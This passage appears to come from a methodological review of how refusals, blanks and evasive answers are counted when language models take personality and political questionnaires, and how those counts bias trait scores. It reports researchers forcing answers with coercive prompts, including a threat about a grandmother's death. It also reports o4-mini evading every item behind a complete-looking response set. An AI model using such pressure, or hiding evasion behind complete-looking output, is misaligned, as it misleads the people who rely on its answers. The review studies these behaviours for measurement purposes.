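| "I don't have a vivid imagination." | Refusal | Invalid | Non-answer |
| "Imagination and realism both have their place." | Neither | Invalid | Non-answer |
| "This question only makes sense for a person." | Neither | Invalid | Non-answer |
| "2, because I invent stories with ease." | Answer | Invalid | Answer |

The phrase search gives a refusal rate of 20 per cent, the retry rule 60 per cent and the judge 80 per cent. A careful human reader would probably count only the fourth reply as a refusal, which also gives 20 per cent, but the phrase search counted a different reply. A method can therefore get the total right while misidentifying which items a model declined, and those errors matter when someone calculates trait scores from the remaining items.

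### Midpoint answers as possible refusals

If a model in this example had replied only "3", the phrase search and the retry rule would both have recorded an answer, and the judge probably would have too. But a 3 can mean that the description fits moderately well, that the model is avoiding a choice, or that the item does not apply to it.

The usual checks on questionnaire data do not separate these meanings. Reverse-scoring an item turns a 3 into 6 − 3 = 3, so a model that answers 3 to both "is talkative" and "tends to be quiet" looks perfectly consistent. Reversing the order of the options also leaves the midpoint in place. A model that evaded every item with a 3 would therefore score perfectly on Lee and colleagues' test of sensitivity to option order, and its answers would be identical in every run. Asking for an explanation helps only if the judge looks for evasion, because a judge checking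 only for consistency would accept "3, as I have no view either way".

Midpoint evasion is more of a concern when a study reports almost no refusals. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* required replies in JSON and obtained a usable number from 99.96 per cent of 258,097 responses, and no model's refusal rate reached 0.1 per cent. Any reluctance would have had to appear in the numbers. The study reports that every model's answers to every item varied, so no model gave the same item a 3 in all 30 runs. But most of its items describe how a chatbot behaves, and a model has less reason to evade those than an item about moods.

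Shao and colleagues' averages also suggest that choosing the midpoint is not the main way models avoid answering, at least when they may reply N/A. The averages for emotional stability, conscientiousness and agreeableness were among those furthest above the midpoint, which could not happen if most answers were 3s. Extraversion was not among the traits with the largest departures from the midpoint, and it also drew many blanks, so evasive midpoints are most likely there. However, an average near 3 could equally come from a mixture of 2s and 4s, and only the individual answers would show which it was.

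An experiment could show how often models choose the midpoint, 3 on a five-point scale, instead of refusing. Researchers would give the same items to the same models twice, once with a "does not apply to me" option and once without. If the option drew 18 per cent of the replies and the share of 3s fell from 30 to 12 per cent, most of the lost 3s had probably stood in for refusals. If the option instead drew evenly from all five numbers, models would not be using the midpoint in particular to avoid answering. Until someone runs this test, it seems best to count a 3 as an answer and report the share of 3s next to the refusal rate.

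### What a study must report

Two refusal rates are comparable only if both studies counted the same kind of reply. A study therefore needs to report separate counts for refusals, evasive replies, format errors and, where a judge checks explanations, contradictory scores. Shao and colleagues recommend this kind of separation for future work. With separate counts, a reader can calculate either a refusal rate or a non-answer rate.

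A refusal rate can also depend on the exact prompt, whether it offered N/A or a midpoint, the limit on reply length and the number of attempts. Studies that allow retries should report both the first-attempt rate and the final one. The denominator also matters, because studies sometimes exclude items. Huang used 20 dilemmas but based the main results on 18, because two about animals triggered refusals from particular providers. That was reasonable for a study of how models choose, but a refusal rate calculated on the remaining 18 would miss those refusals.

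Finally, a study should have people read a sample of replies to test its counting rule, including some that the program did not flag. Suppose a program flags 40 of 100 replies as refusals, and readers find that a tenth of the flagged replies were answers and a fifth of the other 60 were refusals. The corrected count is 36 + 12 = 48. Checking only the flagged replies would have lowered the count from 40 to 36, when it should have gone up. Publishing every raw reply, including those from failed attempts, would let other researchers apply a single rule to several studies. This is the only way to compare published rates that were counted under different rules.

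## Open-ended answers, multiple choice and option probabilities

The answer format determines which replies a test allows, and a counting rule can only sort those replies. In the open-ended format, the model writes freely and someone infers its choice from the text afterwards, so it can answer, hedge, argue both sides or decline. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists the options and tells the model to pick one, so it can decline only by ignoring the instruction. A prompt that asks for only a number also leaves no room for the model's usual explanation that it is an AI.

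In option-probability scoring, the researcher looks up how likely the model is to begin its reply with each option's label and records the most likely label as the answer. The model never writes a reply, so the refusal rate is zero for every model, even one that would have refused in writing.

### Refusals by older models in two formats

Lee and colleagues measured refusals in open-ended and multiple-choice formats. The eight models they tested are from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are out of date. The table gives the average percentage of items refused, with 95 per cent intervals.

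| Test | Open-ended | Multiple choice | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFI | 53.9 ± 4.0 | 30.8 ± 3.7 | 23.1 |
| IPIP-NEO | 49.5 ± 1.6 | 28.1 ± 1.4 | 21.4 |
| Short Dark Triad | 45.7 ± 5.2 | 27.7 ± 4.5 | 18.0 |
| Anthropic-Eval, Big Five | 41.7 ± 0.5 | 17.4 ± 0.4 | 24.3 |
| Anthropic-Eval, Dark Triad | 40.6 ± 0.6 | 14.8 ± 0.4 | 25.8 |

Lee and colleagues write that the problem "did not significantly improve" with multiple choice, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. Refusals fell by about two-fifths on the three human questionnaires, and the intervals for the two formats are far from overlapping. Perhaps they meant that too many refusals remained, which is true, since the models still refused more than a quarter of the items.

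The intervals shrink as the questionnaires get longer, from 5.2 points for 27 items to 1.6 for 300, so they appear to reflect the number of items and not the choice of models. They therefore do not show how far the result generalises to other models, and a different eight could have produced quite different averages.

It is also unclear what changed between the two conditions. Lee and colleagues print three prompt templates for the human questionnaires. All three give the model a scale to answer on, and none includes an option to write freely.

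### What the averages hide

A more detailed set of results gives the percentage of BFI items that each model refused with each template. The first template offers five lettered options. The second asks the model to rate, on a numbered scale, how much a described person is like it, and tells it to answer even if it is not completely sure. The third tells the model that it can reply only with numbers from 1 to 5.

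| Model | Lettered options | Numbered scale | Numbers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-2B-it | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| OLMo-7B-sft | 97.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Tulu2-7B | 100.0 | 54.5 | 11.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 86.4 | 65.9 | 20.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 88.6 | 90.9 | 29.5 |
| Mistral-7B-sft | 81.8 | 79.5 | 88.6 |
| Tulu2-7B-DPO | 100.0 | 97.7 | 95.5 |
| Average | 69.3 | 48.6 | 31.0 |

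These rates probably come from the open-ended condition, although Lee and colleagues describe the measurements as multiple-choice. Averaged over all models and templates, the rates are 49.6 per cent for the BFI, 46.1 for the IPIP-NEO and 45.5 for the Short Dark Triad, which are much closer to the open-ended column of the first table.

Changing the template moved the average by 38 points, more than the 23-point difference between the two formats. It also changed how the models compare. With lettered options, OLMo-7B-sft refuses more items than Mistral-7B-sft, but with either of the other templates, OLMo-7B-sft answers every item while Mistral-7B-sft refuses most of them.

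Models usually refused less often when asked to reply with only numbers, although Mistral-7B-sft refused most often with that template. The templates differ in several ways, so the numbers-only instruction may not explain the whole drop in refusals.

The extra answers were often poor. Lee and colleagues also reversed the scale and counted how often a model's answer changed in meaning. GPT-3.5 and Gemma-2B-it are the best test, because they refused almost nothing with any template. Neither changed any BFI answers with lettered options, but with numbers only, GPT-3.5 changed 79.5 per cent and Gemma-2B-it changed all of them. The numbers-only template assigns 1 to agreement and 5 to disagreement, the opposite of the usual convention. The models may have kept giving the same number however the prompt defined the scale, in which case a complete set of answers would reveal very little about how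 they describe themselves.

### How option-probability scoring works

A language model writes one token at a time. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the program running it selects one. Option-probability scoring stops before the first selection. The researcher compares the probabilities of the option labels and ignores all other tokens.

Suppose a model receives the item "You are talkative" with five options, from A (very accurate) to E (very inaccurate). The probabilities below are invented.

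| First token of the reply | Probability | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.55 | "I do not have a personality" |
| "As" | 0.25 | "As an AI, I cannot say" |
| "A" | 0.08 | Very accurate, scored 5 |
| "B" | 0.05 | Moderately accurate, scored 4 |
| "C" | 0.03 | Neither, scored 3 |
| "D" | 0.01 | Moderately inaccurate, scored 2 |
| "E" | 0.01 | Very inaccurate, scored 1 |
| Anything else | 0.02 | Various |

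Label A has the highest probability of the five labels, so the scorer records "very accurate". But the model would start its reply with A only 8 per cent of the time and would write a refusal 80 per cent of the time. At a temperature of zero, where the program always selects the most likely token, the model would refuse on every run.

A researcher could use all five probabilities instead of only the largest. The labels have a total probability of 0.18, so the weighted mean is

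(5 × 0.08 + 4 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.03 + 2 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.01) / 0.18 = 4.0

Now suppose a second model gives every label five times as much probability, including 0.40 for A and 0.25 for B. The labels now total 0.90, so this model would almost always answer. Its score is also 4.0, because the factor of five cancels out. Neither version of the method distinguishes a model that answers from one that refuses, but a study could also report the labels' total probability, 0.18 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, using the probabilities it already has.

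Reading the probabilities of the option labels requires no program to interpret replies, and it works on base models, which often fail to follow an instruction to pick an option. Lee and colleagues used this method for the personality scores on their own test, averaging each label's probability over two arrangements of the options. But the method requires access to the model's probabilities, which developers of closed models may not provide.

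### When the first token and the written answer disagree

In the invented example, the model would refuse in its written answer even though A is the most probable label. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often real models produce such mismatches. They asked three sizes of Llama 2 and three models from Mistral 414 survey questions on public issues, such as opinions of the United Nations. They asked each question ten times, with the options in different orders. "Refused" was one of the options, so the first-token method could in principle record a refusal.

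This comparison required a reliable way to classify the written replies. A simple search for option letters classified only 55 per cent of a test sample correctly, whereas a classifier trained on human judgements reached 99 per cent.

The first-token answer differed from the written one on 66.2 per cent of questions for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and on 13.3 per cent for the 70-billion-parameter version. Refusals explained much of the mismatch, since the smaller model refused about half of the questions in writing. But the two methods also disagreed on many questions the models answered. A reply can open with "Sure!" before giving an option, so its first token contains no answer.

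Stricter instructions made mismatches less common but did not eliminate them. Five of the six models had fewer mismatches when the prompt told them to start with a single letter than when it only asked for one of the options. Adding an example of the answer format usually made mismatches more common. The example ended with "Answer: C", and the first-token method then selected C for the largest Llama 2 about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent under the single-letter instruction. The model's written answers were spread more evenly.

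Scoring a model by its first-token probabilities could hide refusals even on a test with right and wrong answers. The smallest Llama 2 failed a section on moral scenarios because its written answers refused every question, but its first-token probabilities gave it a far higher score.

*Look at the Text* (2024), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, found that written answers were also more robust to changes in the prompt. First-token answers were similarly robust only where they matched the written answers, which they did in one model, a version of Mistral.

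These experiments tested opinions and knowledge rather than self-descriptions, and developers have since replaced the models used. The larger Llama 2's lower mismatch rate suggests that the problem shrinks as models get better at following instructions. It may shrink less for personality items, because a model that follows instructions well may still have learned to deny having a personality. Researchers who rely on option probabilities should therefore also have the model write answers to at least a sample of items, and compare those answers with the probabilities.

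### Forced answers and free ones

Researchers can also word the prompt to push a model to answer. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of this in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, using the Political Compass Test, which has respondents rate 62 propositions from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no midpoint. They found 12 earlier studies that gave this test to language models, and ten of these used prompts designed to make the model pick an option.

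They first listed the options without insisting that the model choose one. Four of the ten models, including both versions of GPT-4, gave no valid answers. The most compliant, an early Mistral-7B-Instruct, gave valid answers to 75.8 per cent of the propositions. The researchers then read 100 of the invalid replies. In 95 of them, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, and in 63 it presented arguments for both sides. They labelled only six as refusals, so counting only those would have missed most of the models' reluctance to answer.

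Next they added increasingly forceful instructions, starting with "Only answer with the label" and ending with a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. The same pressure had very different effects:

- GPT-3.5 gave valid answers to at least 80.6 per cent of the propositions.
- GPT-4 still gave almost none.
- The Llama 2 models complied with plain instructions but stopped answering when the prompt mentioned bad consequences.

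Forcing therefore did not guarantee complete data, and a prompt that worked on one model could increase the blanks from another.

Finally, they compared multiple-choice answers with free text from the two most compliant models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The free-text prompts asked for something a user might request, such as a blog post giving an opinion on the proposition. For 19 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in multiple choice but mostly disagreed in free text. Mistral-7B-Instruct did the same for 23.

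No proposition moved from disagreement to agreement, though some should have if the change of format had only added random variation. Either the multiple-choice prompts encouraged agreement or the writing tasks encouraged disagreement. A tendency to agree would also distort personality scores wherever reverse-worded items do not fully cancel it.

Both answer formats in this experiment were forced, because the free-text prompts also told the model to take a clear stance. Free text was also not a stable standard, since GPT-3.5 both agreed and disagreed with 13 of the propositions when the researchers varied the writing task. It contradicted itself on 23 when they reworded the multiple-choice prompt.

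### Evidence from newer models

Newer models often return a number when a prompt demands one. In the 2026 study that required replies in JSON, they did so almost every time. Shao and colleagues also allowed N/A and still had blanks after retries, but the two studies' items differed too much to attribute the gap in response rates to the N/A option alone.

In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) asked eleven open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Mistral families to rate fictional people and situations, such as how fair a worker's wage was, by replying with only a number. Base models gave invalid replies far more often than instruction-tuned ones, usually by ignoring the format or listing several options. A few of the instruction-tuned models' invalid replies were refusals, such as a statement that the model could not make a hiring decision. These results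 are weak evidence about items such as "I worry about things", because rating someone else's wage does not require a model to describe itself.

Weeber and colleagues also found reason to doubt what the numbers measured. Instruction-tuned models rated members of marginalised groups more favourably, but tests that were less explicit about bias still showed bias against these groups. In one of those tests, the models continued the opening of a Wikipedia text in their own words. The tests differed in content as well as format, so format may not explain the different results.

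Song and colleagues avoided option labels by scoring whole replies. They took real questions that people had put to chatbots or advice forums, each with five prepared replies, and used ratings from 681 people to link the replies to traits. For each reply they calculated

log P(reply) = log P(first token) + log P(second token, given the first) + …

and averaged the results for each trait. The more probability a model gives to agreeable replies, for example, the higher agreeableness ranks in its profile.

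Across eight open models, including Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS, these trait rankings had an average correlation of only 0.26 with the rankings from the 44-item BFI. Rankings from the 44-item and 10-item versions of the BFI had an average correlation of 0.77. Each ranking has only five traits, so the correlations for single models are noisy, and they ranged from −0.50 to 0.90. Longer replies tend to have lower total probabilities, but the gap remained after Song and colleagues adjusted for length. Their result suggests that a model's rating-scale answers are a poor guide to which replies it is more likely to give. The questions changed along with the answer format, so the result does not isolate the effect of the format.

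Like scoring labels, scoring whole replies can detect a refusal only if one of the prepared replies is a refusal.

None of these newer studies repeats Röttger and colleagues' comparison using personality items, so it is unclear how often a current model's forced self-rating would differ from what it would write about itself freely.

### Forced choice between two statements

Psychologists also use "forced choice" for a different kind of test, in which respondents say which of two statements describes them better. This format is meant to prevent flattering answers, not refusals. On a Likert scale, respondents can claim to be both organised and kind, but a forced-choice item makes them favour one.

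Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tried this with nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They paired 60 Big Five statements so that the two in each pair differed in desirability by at most 0.18 points on a nine-point scale. The models rated the statements both in pairs and one at a time on a Likert scale, first when told to be honest and then when told to make a good impression. Telling them to make a good impression shifted the Likert scores strongly towards the desirable end but affected the paired scores much less.

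If each choice between two statements earned one point for a trait, every model would finish with 30 points in total and could score higher on extraversion only by scoring lower on something else. The scores therefore couldn't show that one model is higher than another on every trait. To avoid this, Okada and colleagues used a statistical model that treats each comparison as the difference between how well the two statements fit and estimates the trait levels from all the comparisons together.

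It is not known whether paired statements would reduce refusals. The models in this experiment played invented people with assigned personalities, so they had a human character to describe. They also compared the statements on a seven-point scale, where a model can avoid choosing by picking the middle.

### Whether to force an answer

The main argument for forcing models to answer is that it makes them comparable, because their trait scores no longer depend on which items each model skipped. Fixed options are also easier to score than free text. Weeber and colleagues counted free-text replies as invalid partly because converting them to numbers would have required too much interpretation.

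*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test as a consistent and manageable basis for large-scale comparison, but concedes that fixed options lose much of what a model might write. It also cites work by Rozado, who found that models leaned in the same political direction across different tests.

That defence works better for broad conclusions than for precise scores. When Röttger and colleagues reworded their forced-choice prompt in ten ways, GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B-Instruct stayed on the libertarian left throughout, but each model moved further than the distance between Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's positions on the same test in 2020. A finding about which side a model leans to could hold despite such shifts, but a ranking of models with similar scores might not.

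The main argument against forcing a model to choose an option is that users may never see the behaviour this produces. Suppose a model always tells users that it has no feelings but picks 2 for "I worry about things" when a prompt demands a number. Its neuroticism score includes the 2 but not the denial that users see. Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model takes a side only when forced to, researchers have no good reason to draw conclusions about the model from that answer.

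This objection is strong when a personality profile is meant to describe how a chatbot treats its users. It is weaker when researchers want a model to stand in for survey participants, because they will also force its answers in the actual study, so forced answers are the behaviour they need to measure.

A study could collect both kinds of answer by asking each item in free text first, then requiring a number in a separate request. Suppose a model answers 20 of 50 items in free text, and 18 of those answers match its forced ones. It declines the other 30 and gives numbers for them only when required to. Readers would then know that 60 per cent of the answers behind the profile replaced a non-answer, and could compare models on their forced scores, their free answers or how often they declined.

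## How refusal rates differ between models, versions and languages

In April 2026, Shao and colleagues gave nine models the same items, instructions and number of attempts, and one model left nearly 20 times as many items blank as another. Across five runs in each language, 13.32 per cent of items remained blank after all retries.

| Model | Developer | Non-answer rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek (China) | 37.81% |
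| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | ByteDance (China) | 21.03% |
| Kimi-K2 | Moonshot AI (China) | 20.26% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Google | 16.84% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 10.90% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | OpenAI | 4.65% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 and Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | Anthropic | About 3% each |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | Google | 1.94% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 produced almost a third of all the blanks. Without it, the average of the other eight models would be 10.3 per cent.

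Refusal rates can differ widely between models from the same developer. The two Claude models had nearly equal rates, but GPT-5.4 left more than twice as many items blank as its mini version, and Gemini-2.5-Flash left almost nine times as many blank as Flash-Lite. In both of those pairs, the smaller and cheaper model answered more. Smaller models may be more likely to ignore the prompt's condition for replying N/A and pick a number instead. The developers may also have trained the versions differently.

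Sampling settings could explain some of the differences in refusal rates between developers, because Shao and colleagues left the temperature at each provider's default. A model whose replies barely vary will probably repeat its N/A on all five attempts, while one with more random replies has five chances to produce a number. Default temperatures seem less likely to explain the differences within a model family, since versions from one developer often share a default.

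### English and Chinese

The nine models together left 17.16 per cent of items blank in English and 9.48 per cent in Chinese. Every model had a higher rate in English, but two account for much of the difference. Kimi-K2 left 34.06 per cent blank in English and 6.45 per cent in Chinese, and DeepSeek-V3.2 left 44.90 and 30.71 per cent. The other seven models together left 10.8 per cent blank in English and 6.9 per cent in Chinese.

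The language also changes how the models rank. Kimi-K2 had the second-highest rate in English. In Chinese, at least three models left more blanks than it did: DeepSeek-V3.2, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and Gemini-2.5-Flash. (Shao and colleagues do not state the last two models' rates by language in the text, but they describe DeepSeek's gap of 14.2 points as one of the two largest. Doubao's Chinese rate therefore cannot have been below 13.9 per cent, or Gemini-2.5-Flash's below 9.7.)

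Part of the difference may come from the instructions, because the Chinese prompt is not an exact translation of the English one. The English prompt tells the model to "choose exactly one response", while the Chinese prompt tells it that it must choose one option and only one, which may discourage N/A. The English prompt forbids role-play in general, while the Chinese prompt forbids playing a human, which could encourage N/A. Both versions allow N/A three times. The gap alone therefore doesn't show that models learned to decline mainly from English training text. Giving the Chinese items with English instructions, and the reverse, would separate the effect of the items from that of the instructions.

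Translation could also matter, if the Chinese wording of an item applies more easily to an AI. Shao and colleagues compared each item across languages within the same model and run, and found that the language effects were concentrated in a subset of items. But the effects also varied between models, even though every model received the same translations, so translation cannot fully explain them.

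### Chinese and international developers

The three models from Chinese developers left an average of 26.37 per cent of items blank, compared with 6.80 per cent for the six models from American developers. Shao and colleagues treat this difference as exploratory.

There are 84 ways to pick three models out of nine. For each trait, the researchers calculated the difference between the chosen three and the other six for every selection, then counted how many differences were at least as large as the one between the three Chinese models and the rest. They did this for 20 traits but not for the overall refusal rate. Applying the same test to the overall rate gives a p-value of 1/84, or 0.012, because the three Chinese models have the three highest rates and no other selection gives as large a difference in either direction.

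That looks like strong evidence until one notices that the six international models are three pairs of siblings. If each developer counts once, there are six values:

- DeepSeek 37.8, ByteDance 21.0 and Moonshot AI 20.3 per cent
- Google 9.4, OpenAI 7.8 and Anthropic 3.2 per cent

There are 20 ways to pick three developers out of six. The real grouping and the same grouping with its sides swapped tie for the largest difference, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. That is the lowest p-value possible with three developers on each side, however large the gap.

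The tests on single traits must also be corrected for false positives, because there are 20 of them. With the correction that Shao and colleagues used, a trait with the lowest possible p-value, 1/84, is significant at the usual 5 per cent level only if at least four other traits also reach that value.

The international group also contains several small, cheap versions, while the Chinese group contains none. If only GPT-5.4, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude-Sonnet-4.5 represent the international side, its average rises to about 10 per cent, and the gap shrinks from 19.6 to roughly 16 percentage points. Even if the difference were well established, it could come from training data, the developers' policies or how each model interprets this particular prompt.

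### Recognising a model by its blanks

Shao and colleagues tested whether each model skipped items haphazardly or tended to leave the same ones blank each time. They represented each combination of model, language and run as a row of zeros and ones, with a 1 for each blank item, which gave 90 rows. They trained four standard classifiers on the 72 rows from four of the runs, then used each one to predict which model produced the 18 rows from the fifth. They repeated this until each run had been held out once.

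The classifiers identified the right model 67 to 78 per cent of the time using only which questions it had left blank, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. They were right 81 to 83 per cent of the time when they used the answers themselves. A model's pattern of blanks is therefore reproducible and partly specific to that model.

It is less clear how much of this success depends on *which* items were blank, because a classifier can tell DeepSeek-V3.2 from Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite by the number of blanks alone. Training a classifier on only that number would show how much the location of the blanks adds. Combining blanks with answers raised the accuracy only to about 84 per cent, roughly one more correct row in 90 than the best result from answers alone. The blanks therefore mostly duplicated the information in the answers that helped identify the model.

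Shao and colleagues also trained classifiers on one language and tested them on the other. The best reached 78 per cent from English to Chinese and 73 per cent from Chinese to English. Some habits evidently carry over between languages, although these two results do not measure the habit of leaving blanks separately.

A model can be easy to recognise even if it differs little from the rest, because a classifier can use small differences if they recur in every run. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families and found that differences between models accounted for only 3 per cent of the variance in scores.

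### The same models under other prompts

DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 were also among the 25 models in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. That study collected its questionnaire data between 19 and 26 March 2026, about three weeks before Shao and colleagues began. Every model in it had a refusal rate below 0.1 per cent.

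Most of the 344 items describe how a chatbot behaves, which could explain why models answered them, but the 44 items from the human BFI also caused few refusals. Each model gave 10,320 responses, so a refusal rate below 0.1 per cent means at most ten refusals. Even if all ten were among the 1,320 responses to the BFI, DeepSeek-V3.2 would have refused BFI items less than 1 per cent of the time. The few refusals that persisted came from safety filters at two other developers, xAI and Xiaomi.

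The most obvious reason for the contrast with Shao and colleagues' results is the prompt, which required a whole number from 1 to 5 and offered no N/A option. The program also retried any reply it could not parse until it got one it could, which removed many potential non-answers from the count.

Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, gave 11 psychological questionnaires in Russian to 22 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4. They told the models "You are a human" and included an entire questionnaire in each request. They had tested several prompts beforehand and chose the one that produced the fewest refusals and the most usable answers. Eleven models had no missing responses.

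| Model | N/A offered | Whole number required | Told that it is a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37.81% blank | Below 0.1% refused | Not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.90% blank | Below 0.1% refused | None missing |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 4.65% blank | Below 0.1% refused | None missing |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | About 3% blank | Below 0.1% refused | Not tested |

The columns differ in items, language and counting rules as well as in the prompt, so no single change accounts for the whole contrast. The rate of 37.81 per cent describes how DeepSeek-V3.2 behaves when it is invited to skip items that do not apply to an AI, and is not a fixed property of the model.

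Smaller changes to a prompt or model may also affect non-answer rates. From 25 to 28 June, Shao and colleagues repeated their tests with a slightly reworded prompt that still offered N/A. The non-answer rate changed most on the IPIP markers, the most widely used personality test in their set. Because two months had passed, they could not tell whether the rewording or unannounced model updates caused the change.

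### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. These steps could make refusals more likely if they lead the model to conclude that an item does not apply to it, or less likely if they help it work out which number fits best. Shao and colleagues did not enable any additional reasoning mode, so their results don't show whether reasoning raises or lowers refusal rates.

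Results for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, differed greatly across three other studies. Xie and colleagues got valid replies from it 84.59 per cent of the time without any special prompt, the second-highest share among their six models. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument*, its refusal rate was below 0.1 per cent, as was every other model's. But in Fedorinina and colleagues' tests it had 53 missing responses, the most of all 22 models.

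Fedorinina and colleagues attribute most of those 53 to formatting, because DeepSeek-R1 usually attempted the task. They also write that the model refused the questionnaire on attachment styles, so formatting may not explain all 53. A reasoning model's steps can use up the tokens allowed for its reply, so the 25-model study raised its limit from 512 to 4,096 for four such models, including DeepSeek-R1. This probably prevented some failures that would have looked like non-answers.

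GPT-OSS-20B came second with 17 missing responses, but for a different reason. It refused on safety grounds or asked for more information about the user. The larger GPT-OSS-120B had only two missing responses. Shao and colleagues found the opposite for GPT-5.4 and Gemini-2.5-Flash, where the smaller version answered more, so model size has no consistent effect across these studies. Fedorinina and colleagues don't report the total number of responses requested, and it is unclear whether each missing response is an item, a trait score or a whole questionnaire, so the counts can be used to rank the models but not to calculate refusal rates.

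A complete questionnaire from a reasoning model can also hide a refusal. OpenAI's o4-mini had only one missing response, but when Fedorinina and colleagues asked the models afterwards to explain their answers, one of o4-mini's explanations was that it had no real self to base preferences on and had therefore always answered 1. This explanation may not describe how the model arrived at its answers, but if it does, the questionnaire counts as complete even though the model evaded every item.

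None of these studies tested the same model with reasoning on and off, which would measure the effect directly.

### Why the older rates do not show a trend

Xie and colleagues tested an earlier set of models with the original questionnaires and no added prompt. Refusal rates also differed widely between those models.

| Model | Valid replies |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87.26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.59% |
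| GLM-4-plus | 78.71% |
| GPT-4o | 63.71% |
| GPT-4 | 56.52% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.94% |

These figures may not be comparable with the 2026 results, which count items left blank rather than invalid replies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave invalid replies to half of its items, and its successors left about 3 per cent blank, which could look like a large change in Anthropic's training. DeepSeek would seem to have gone the other way, from 15 per cent invalid replies with R1 to 38 per cent blanks with V3.2.

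The two studies measured different things, however. Xie and colleagues included scales on career interests and thinking styles, set the temperature to zero, and counted a reply as invalid if its number contradicted its explanation. Shao and colleagues could not check for such contradictions because their prompt asked for no explanation. They also let models answer N/A, which should raise the number of blanks, and retried each failure up to four times, which lowers it.

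The retries alone could explain why Claude's failure rate appears to fall from 50 to 3 per cent. If the newer Claude models gave invalid replies on half of all attempts, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, five independent attempts at each item would leave about 3 per cent of items blank, almost exactly the rate that Shao and colleagues report. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, however, because a model that declines an item once will tend to decline it again.

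To establish a real trend, researchers would have to test successive versions with the same prompt and counting rule. Fedorinina and colleagues did this for several OpenAI models, but their prompt had removed nearly all refusals. GPT-4.1 had one missing response, and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had none. The newest model, called GPT-5.6-Luna in some parts of the paper and GPT-6-Luna in others, had seven.

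## How refusals distort scores and rankings

How much refusals distort a model's trait scores depends on how many items it refused and how it would have answered them. Refusal rates alone therefore don't show whether two models' scores are comparable, even when the rates are identical or very different.

Let r be the share of a trait's items that a model refuses, A the mean of the answers it gave, and M the mean of the answers it would have given to the refused items, all after reverse-scoring. Its mean over the full set of items would then be

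F = (1 − r)A + rM

and its published score, A, exceeds that full mean by

A − F = r(A − M)

If a model refuses a quarter of the items and would have scored one point lower on those than on the rest, its published score is 0.25 points too high.

Suppose that models X and Y would both answer eight items with 4, 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 2, 2. X answers all eight and scores 3.0. Y declines the four items it would have answered with 2, so its published score is 4.0. Here r is 0.5 and A − M is 2, which gives an error of 1.0. Y appears a full point higher than X on a five-point scale, although both models would give the same answer to every item.

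For any two models, the published gap is

A_X − A_Y = (F_X − F_Y) + r_X(A_X − M_X) − r_Y(A_Y − M_Y)

The observed gap between two models' mean scores is the gap between their full means plus the difference between their errors. Refusals leave the gap unchanged only if the two errors are equal.

### Equal and unequal refusal rates

Models with the same refusal rate can still have different errors in their scores. If X had declined the four items on which it would have answered 4, both models would have a refusal rate of 50 per cent, but X would score 2.0 and Y 4.0. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026), a study of small language models, moved a fixed number of refusals to different items. Measures that compared the models item by item detected the change, but aggregate measures did not.

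Unequal refusal rates don't bias the mean if refusals are unrelated to the answers the model would have given, because A and M are then equal on average. For example, if Y refused one item it would have answered with a 4 and another it would have answered with a 2, its score would still be 3.0.

Random refusals leave a trait's score unchanged on average, but they can shift it in any single run when the trait has only eight or ten items. There are 70 ways to decline four of the eight items in the example. Of these, 36 leave the mean at 3.0, 32 move it by half a point, and 2 move it by a full point. A model that refused four items at random would therefore have nearly an even chance of a score that was off by at least half a point. Repeating the questionnaire would correct this only if the model made a new random selection each time, but Shao and colleagues found that models tend to leave the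 same items blank in every run.

The formula also applies to one model under two prompts. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) found that models' missing answers often varied with the experimental condition. In one of its four studies, the prompt that gave models a motivation affected every model's missing answers, and in another the control condition did. A difference between conditions could therefore come partly from comparing different sets of remaining answers.

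### Three kinds of missing data

The usual classification of missing data goes back to a 1976 paper by the statistician Donald Rubin. Answers are *missing completely at random* if the blanks have no systematic cause, such as when a server drops a few requests. The remaining answers are then a fair sample of the full set.

Answers are *missing at random* if the blanks depend only on things the researcher has recorded. Despite the name, the blanks can follow a strong pattern. Suppose a questionnaire measures a trait with six items about moods and four about habits. A model answers two of the mood items, both with a 2, and all four habit items with a 4. The plain average is 20/6 = 3.33. If its answers to the skipped mood items would also have averaged 2, the researcher can recover the full mean by weighting each topic by its number of items, which gives (6 × 2 + 4 × 4)/10 = 2.8.

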